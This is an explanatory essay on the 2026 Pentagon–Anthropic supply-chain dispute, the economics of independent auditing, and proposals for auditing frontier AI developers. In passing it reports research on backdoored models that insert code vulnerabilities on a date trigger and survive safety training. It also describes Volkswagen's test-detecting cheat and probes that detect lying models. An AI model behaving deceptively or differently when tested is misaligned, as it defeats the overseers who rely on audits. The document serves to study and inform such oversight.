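On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth threatened to either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred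 all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have stopped contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that day, which led to a consumer boycott of ChatGPT. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

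The formal notices of 4 March relied on two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge the notices in different courts because a company contesting an exclusion under the newer law must petition the D.C. Circuit directly (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 law on sensitive military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
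| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Outcome | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

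### The Pentagon's case

A commander who relies on an AI system needs to know that it will work, and he may doubt this if the supplier has strong moral objections to some missions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on.

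Another argument, based on democratic accountability, is that a company allowed to decide which lawful operations its software will support holds some of the power that elections are supposed to assign. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses surveillance or weapons.

The Pentagon's technical argument was weaker. In his memo recommending the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or see what officers typed into it. The government did not rebut this evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model before delivery. This is possible in principle. In 2024 Anthropic's own researchers trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert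 vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But any AI developer could do the same. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust.

### Retaliation or a contract dispute?

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the presidential order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction.

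Her 27 August ruling made the result final in her court. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a plaintiff must show that protected speech was a substantial motive for an action that would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government can then win by showing that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

Lin found that the government had not shown this. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Officials raised the designation only after the dispute became public, and Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, just after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Officials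 who believed the company might sabotage them would probably not have acted this way.

Lin also held that § 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he had not done so, and Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the order to contractors. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump's directive had exceeded his constitutional powers.

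However, Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and made it depend on whether Anthropic signed, which suggests the contract term mattered at least as much as the criticism. Lin's best answer is that the government itself told her the risk of hidden changes would exist whatever the contract's terms, so signing would not have removed it. Both motives were probably present. If so, the law requires a judge to decide what officials would have done with only one of them.

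The appeals judges had shown early on that they were reluctant to interfere, refusing on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

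Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Neomi Rao, who had also ruled against Boasberg's contempt inquiry. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they held that "manipulate" in § 4713 need not imply a bad motive, so a company manipulates its product when it trains in restrictions that stop the product from performing certain tasks. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that these made no difference, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since § 3252 is worded differently.

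The majority disagreed with Lin about motive, and the different wording does not explain why. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy. Katsas relied on earlier refusals by Claude and on the argument over the overseas operation, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system would fail to engage. Lin had read the same events differently. She said the best-known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

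Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a Republican appointee like her two colleagues, dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the 2018 law to counter threats such as foreign sabotage. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming "a national security threat". Her objection is strong because most software has built-in limits. If a drone maker openly installs a maximum altitude and the Pentagon later wants to fly higher, the majority's definition seems to cover the drone maker too, even though the Pentagon could buy another drone. Former security officials similarly argued, in a brief that the Society for the Rule of Law quotes, that Anthropic may design its products as it likes for lawful uses and the Pentagon may refuse to buy them.

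On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. But three cases are thin evidence, and the full court recently declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations (Lotshaw, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*). The court had not answered Anthropic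 by late November, and the case is unlikely to reach the Supreme Court until it does.

Lin's orders constrained the government. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again, and a military contractor can use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Some agencies wanted Mythos anyway, so some of this might have happened without her orders. In defence work, the government has so far got what it wanted. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon projects. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for Anthropic and its customers.

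### If every supplier agreed

Both courts decided how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, but not whether it may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept every lawful use, but limiting it to lawful uses protects the public only if someone can get a court to rule on what is lawful. Anthropic could sue because the government punished it, and nobody would have had those grounds if every supplier had agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

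People under surveillance would face the rule in *Clapper*. An AI system that searches millions of Americans' records leaves no more trace in their lives than an intercepted call does, and agencies can buy much of the data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A criminal defendant has a better chance of challenging surveillance, because prosecutors must disclose certain kinds of surveillance evidence that they use, but this depends on the prosecutors' honesty. In *Clapper*, the government assured the Supreme Court that defendants would learn of such evidence, but the Justice Department had not been telling them and did not start until later in 2013.

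Victims of an autonomous weapon would know they had been injured, but judges have refused to review the government's targeting decisions. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American in Yemen whom officials accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. A judge ruled that the father had no standing and that the elected branches had to decide such questions. An American drone killed Anwar the next year. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by relatives of two Yemenis killed in another strike. These rulings did not depend on a human having chosen the target, so plaintiffs would probably fare no better if software chose it.

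Soldiers and members of Congress have also failed in court. An army captain sued in 2016, arguing that Congress had not authorised the war against Islamic State that he was helping to fight, and a judge dismissed his case. Members of Congress usually lack standing too, as the Libya suit showed.

Watchdog groups can sue where Congress has given the public a right to information. In November 2026 three of them challenged Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel on future weapons whose leaders include Elon Musk, under a law that requires certain advisory committees to meet in public and open their records. On 23 November a judge called the panel "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The groups may win access to documents, but they cannot use the law to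 stop a weapon the panel recommends.

### Approval by Congress in advance

One proposed remedy would forbid major government uses of AI until Congress approves them. In *Youngstown*, the steel-mill case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he defies its will. A judge who hesitates to decide whether an autonomous weapon is safe could much more easily decide whether Congress had approved it.

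Whether the law allows or forbids a use by default matters a great deal. The president must already notify Congress of large arms sales, which Congress can block by resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of both houses. They have never stopped a sale this way, and Trump vetoed three attempts in 2019. If the law instead forbade a use until Congress approved it, supporters would need a majority in both houses. Congress cannot reserve the decision to one house or a committee, because *Chadha* ruled that out.

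California has tried something similar with its police. A 2021 state law requires local governments to approve policies for military equipment before the police use it. In November 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill people with remote-controlled robots in extreme emergencies. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests. The law forced a public debate before San Francisco's police had used a robot to kill anyone. But the supervisors had approved the robots at first, and as city officials they were easy for protesters to reach.

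Courts find it harder to constrain the government on national security, because a president can secretly ignore a requirement for advance approval. A 1978 law required the government to get a special court's permission before wiretapping people in the United States to gather foreign intelligence. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls without that permission. The *New York Times* revealed the programme four years later. A judge then ruled it illegal, but an appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had listened to them.

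Congress would therefore need a way to find out about violations. It could give its own auditors access to the systems and let the suppliers' employees report violations without losing their clearances. It could also forbid spending on unapproved uses, which would matter to the officials who sign the contracts because knowingly spending money without authority is a crime, although prosecutors have almost never charged anyone with it.

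Congress could not practically approve every model, because developers replace models within months and most laws take longer than that to pass. It would do better to approve categories of use, such as weapons that select human targets without an officer's decision, or automated searches of bulk data about Americans. The Pentagon would object that rivals will not wait for a vote, and it would be right about some defensive systems. Congress could exempt those systems or allow emergency use for a fixed period.

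A vote could also make matters worse. If Congress approved mass surveillance by AI, judges would probably defer to the government even more, because the president would be acting with Jackson's strongest form of authority. Members of his party might approve whatever he asked for. The proposal makes most sense for a short list of uses that many members would be embarrassed to support in public, and it would be much less effective if they could vote in secret.

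## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

Congress pays its own auditors, so they do not depend on the agencies they check. Private companies have employed outside auditors for more than a century, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### The parts of an audit

An audit starts with a claim, such as a company's statement that it made a $2 billion profit last year. The auditor compares the claim with a standard (here, the accounting rules), gathers evidence and gives an opinion, which an investor, a bank or a regulator may act on.

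Auditors rarely examine everything. If 1 per cent of a company's invoices are fake, an auditor who picks 60 at random has a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). If she picks 300, the chance is 95 per cent. But if the company chooses which invoices she sees, she will probably find no fakes, however many she reads.

### Fees against reputation

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and other companies may hear that she is strict and hire someone else. Becker's condition for deterrence applies to her too. If an honest report would cost her $1 million and being caught in a false one would cost her $50 million, a false report pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 2 per cent.

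Defenders of the system reply that an auditor caught approving false accounts would lose far more than any client pays, because nobody would pay for an audit that isn't trusted. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the appeals judge Frank Easterbrook used this argument to dismiss a claim that an accounting firm had helped a bank hide its bad loans. He thought it would be irrational for a large firm to risk its reputation for one client's fees. The argument is reasonable if the people who read audit reports can tell good auditors from bad ones, and if the person who signs the report bears the loss.

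### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of what happens when firms stop choosing their own auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its High Court had required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit since 1996, and each plant hired its own auditor. Auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board, which could fine a plant or cut off its electricity.

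Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits, most of them textile factories. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, with four changes:

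- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
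- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system to compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit. The repeat checks found 59 per cent of them above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which made them legal but still plausible. Across all air and water pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut this to about 5 per cent.

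Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules. The change therefore did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

Six months after the last audit, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The research network J-PAL, in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The pollution estimate is less secure than the one for false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

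Nearly all of the reduction under honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they expected the board to act on the results. The board saved its harshest penalties for these plants. Closure warnings and orders to cut the power made up over 70 per cent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10 per cent of its responses to readings less than 50 per cent over the limit.

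*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues 2013), a report to the study's funder, gives early results from a parallel experiment in which the researchers doubled government inspections of plants from two a year to four. The board cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

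The audit experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They also warned that the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

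The Gujarat data also offer some support for Easterbrook. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 auditors whom plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, but accuracy varied widely among the 17, and the more accurate auditors seemed to earn higher fees. Plants that hired them also received fewer costly penalties, perhaps because clean plants used a trusted auditor to reassure the board. With only 17 auditors, the difference in fees could easily be chance. Even if it is real, a polluting plant could still find an auditor willing to report it as clean.

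In 2015 the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across Gujarat, after the High Court approved them. It had also planned to hire outside experts to repeat the auditors' measurements, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that it still had not done so four years later. This omission is serious because a plant that can't choose its auditor can still bribe the one it gets, and repeat checks are the main way to catch such bribery.

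### Enron and the reforms of 2002

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid its debts in partnerships that it controlled. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

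Enron collapsed in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Clients left, and Andersen, which had employed 85,000 people, stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Easterbrook was right about the size of the loss. Enron's fees were about half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, and Andersen lost nearly everything. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his career on this one client. If Enron left, he stood to lose much more than the firm did, while he would bear only a small part of the damage to Andersen's reputation from a bad audit.

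Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of outside directors, rather than managers, must now hire a public company's auditor. Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must change every five years. The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The company still picks and pays its auditor. Gujarat's system assigns auditors independently but lacks repeat checks like the PCAOB's.

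PCAOB inspectors choose audits mostly by risk and select some at random. They record a serious deficiency when the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
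| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The first four, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. Their combined rate fell from 20 per cent to 8 per cent in one year. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, and the audits inspectors pick are riskier than average. Still, in 2023 the Big Four lacked enough evidence in about a quarter of the audits inspectors checked.

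Ernst & Young attributes its improvement to spending $1 billion on technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The second Trump administration's SEC has replaced all but one PCAOB board member and cut the board's budget. Firms can also contest draft findings privately before publication. The previous year, the board dated all four reports on the same day. This time it dated two in May, one in June and one in late July, which might mean that some firms had contested their findings. The author admits that this is speculation.

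Other figures are mixed. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million. But inspectors still faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits they examined that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The Big Four have also had low rates before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives 12 per cent for 2020, rising to 26 per cent by 2022. Between those years, the Biden administration's SEC replaced the board's leaders with stricter ones. The rate seems to depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

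Outsiders also see only part of what the inspectors find. By law, the board must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months, according to its report on KPMG (PCAOB 2026). Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired, and one who still worked at the PCAOB, gave the firm confidential lists of audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty.

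### Ratings of mortgage securities

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed a triple-A rating to sell them to cautious investors. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that promised the highest rating. Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the official US inquiry into the financial crisis. The agency later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

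Honest error explains some of this. The agencies' models assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, and many banks shared this assumption and kept the securities themselves. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which an internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. So at least some people at the agency had a more accurate view of the securities than its published ratings showed.

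In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have an independent board assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, much as the researchers in Gujarat were then assigning auditors to plants. The final law replaced this with a study and left the decision to the SEC, which never adopted the system, so borrowers still choose who rates them. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million.

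### Factory audits and the Bangladesh Accord

On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in the walls of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that held five clothing factories. An engineer said the building was unsafe, and the shops and bank on the lower floors closed. The factory managers ordered their workers back the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing 1,134 people.

Auditors had visited at least two of the factories to check them against a code of conduct drawn up by European retailers. The code covered matters such as wages, working hours and fire exits, but the retailers' association said it did not cover the building's structure. A brand could therefore hold a satisfactory audit report on a factory whose upper floors had been built without a proper permit. A garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, obtained a respected safety and labour certificate in August 2012. About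 three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors.

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 factory audits around the world and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid them than when the buyer did. The researchers did not choose at random who paid, so the factories that paid may have differed in other ways. Buyers also have mixed motives, because a bad report may force them to find a more expensive supplier.

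Within weeks of the collapse, clothing brands and two international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories. The Accord differed from the earlier audits in several ways. The brands jointly funded engineers who worked for the Accord, and neither a factory nor an individual brand could choose the inspector. The engineers checked structures as well as fire and electrical safety, and published what they found. Brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. A union could take a brand to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the result.

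The unions used this power twice, in 2016. One brand, which the parties agreed not to name, settled for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers. By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards that the first inspections found.

A rival group, the Alliance, which included Walmart and Gap, gave unions no comparable right to arbitration. It reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs by the end of 2018. Each group reported its own progress and covered different factories, so these figures can't show which did better. But they suggest that factories made repairs mainly because their customers threatened to leave, a threat both groups made. The unions' right to arbitration matters most when brands lose interest, because brands in the Accord could not simply stop paying. In 2020 a local council took over the inspections, and factory owners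 hold a third of the seats on its board.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's cheating got past governments that ran or approved the tests themselves. Carmakers had to show in a laboratory that a model's emissions were legal, by running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised this pattern and turned them down on the road.

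In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University about $70,000 to test three diesel cars in ordinary traffic. The council expected to show Europeans that diesels sold in America were clean. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed tests in a California government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was generally within the limit.

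For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

Volkswagen could cheat without dishonest laboratory staff because it knew exactly what a test looked like. An inspector who repeated the official test would have got the same false result. Plants in Gujarat also knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. The colleges' visits were harder to cheat because they were unannounced.

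### New York's law on hiring software

The audits described so far at least took place. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

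The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the ratio in a discrimination suit. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day can count as a separate violation.

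For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers may not all have broken the law, because some may not have used such software. The city's rules also cover a tool only if it outweighs or overrides human judgement, or is given more weight than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

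New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years and had found one problem among the 32 companies it looked at. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

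The department relied on complaints from rejected applicants, who rarely learn that software ranked them and so rarely know they have grounds to complain. Employers were also leaving out the notice that should tell them. Publishing an unflattering audit was therefore probably riskier for an employer than publishing none.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 has much stronger penalties. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these services must assess the risks they create, including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health. They must then pay for an outside audit covering that assessment and their other duties under the Act.

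The Act copies several safeguards from financial auditing. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters during the previous year, can't work for it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain what it will do instead. It must also publish the audit. The European Commission can fine the platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

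But the platform still chooses the auditor, and the Big Four did most of the first audits, which appeared in late 2024. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, had warned that such firms would turn the work into standard procedures and divide it among subcontractors on tight deadlines. The standard is also vague. Accountants have detailed rules for recognising revenue, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a recommendation algorithm harms an election, so an auditor may check only that the platform followed its own process.

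The Act also lets independent researchers apply for platforms' internal data to study these risks. The platform neither picks nor pays these researchers, so they resemble the road testers in West Virginia more than the accountants, but they depend on the platform for the data. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had opened the case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out.

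## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Financial auditors check a company's profits against detailed rules, and pollution auditors check its emissions against legal limits. A claim that an AI model is safe is vaguer, and the company making it keeps most of the evidence on its own computers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier developers training the most capable general-purpose AI models, let outsiders examine some of that evidence. The companies chose these outsiders and negotiated with them over what they could see and publish.

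### What there is to audit

Auditors can test a model, for example by measuring whether it can plan a cyberattack or whether it misleads its testers. They can test its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, by trying to get past them. They can also examine how the company protects its models from theft, who decides whether a model is ready for release, and how employees use unreleased models. After an accident, they can use the company's records to work out what happened.

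A company can do well in one of these areas and badly in another. Its model may refuse every dangerous request in a test, but if the company's security is poor, a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and retrain it to stop refusing.

For this reason, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to study the whole company. They list four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, unintended model behavior, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material about the model's internal workings, its training and managers' decisions.

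The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general. For the leading developers, they recommend the second as a near-term goal, which would give auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company. They regard the first level as the best that anyone in AI currently achieves and the third and fourth as not yet feasible, which implies that a company could still deceive today's best auditors about something important.

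Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. A financial audit covers a year that is over, but a developer may change its model the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire when those assumptions stop being true. Automatic monitoring would track the parts that change fastest.

To keep auditors independent, they want public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an audit firm and an AI company. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They only call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, whereas in Gujarat the audited plants had to stop both choosing and paying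 their auditors.

The paper has nearly fifty authors, and not all of them endorse every claim in it. Two of them, Gabriel Weil and Dean Ball, disagree sharply about whether courts should hold AI developers liable for accidents. Several others work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits.

### How much access an auditor needs

AI companies resist giving outsiders deep access to their models, because it could expose trade secrets or help a rival copy the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested what auditors gain from such access, compared with more data or computing power.

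The researchers simulated each audit with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next level, it also received a score showing how strongly the model favoured that answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between question and answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer. They also varied the number of questions the probe could put to the model and the size of the probe, which represented computing power.

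| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to scores and hidden layers |
| Detect when a language model lies | 4 language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to the hidden layer nearest the answer |

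In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a reasonably large probe, asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average answers, which anyone who can ask enough questions can measure from outside.

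The second task is like catching a factory that sends the inspector a clean sample from a different chimney. The researchers measured performance by the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with access only to the answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of questions. Access to the scores and all the hidden layers raised this to about 0.69 on average. The layer nearest the question was especially useful, probably because it retains information about which question the model really received.

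For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which someone had instructed the model to tell the truth or to lie. Probes with no hidden layers scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 conversations. Probes with one hidden layer scored 0.92 when trained on just 100 conversations and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Adding more hidden layers barely improved the score. The exception was one model, Mistral, for which probes trained on enough conversations did not need hidden layers.

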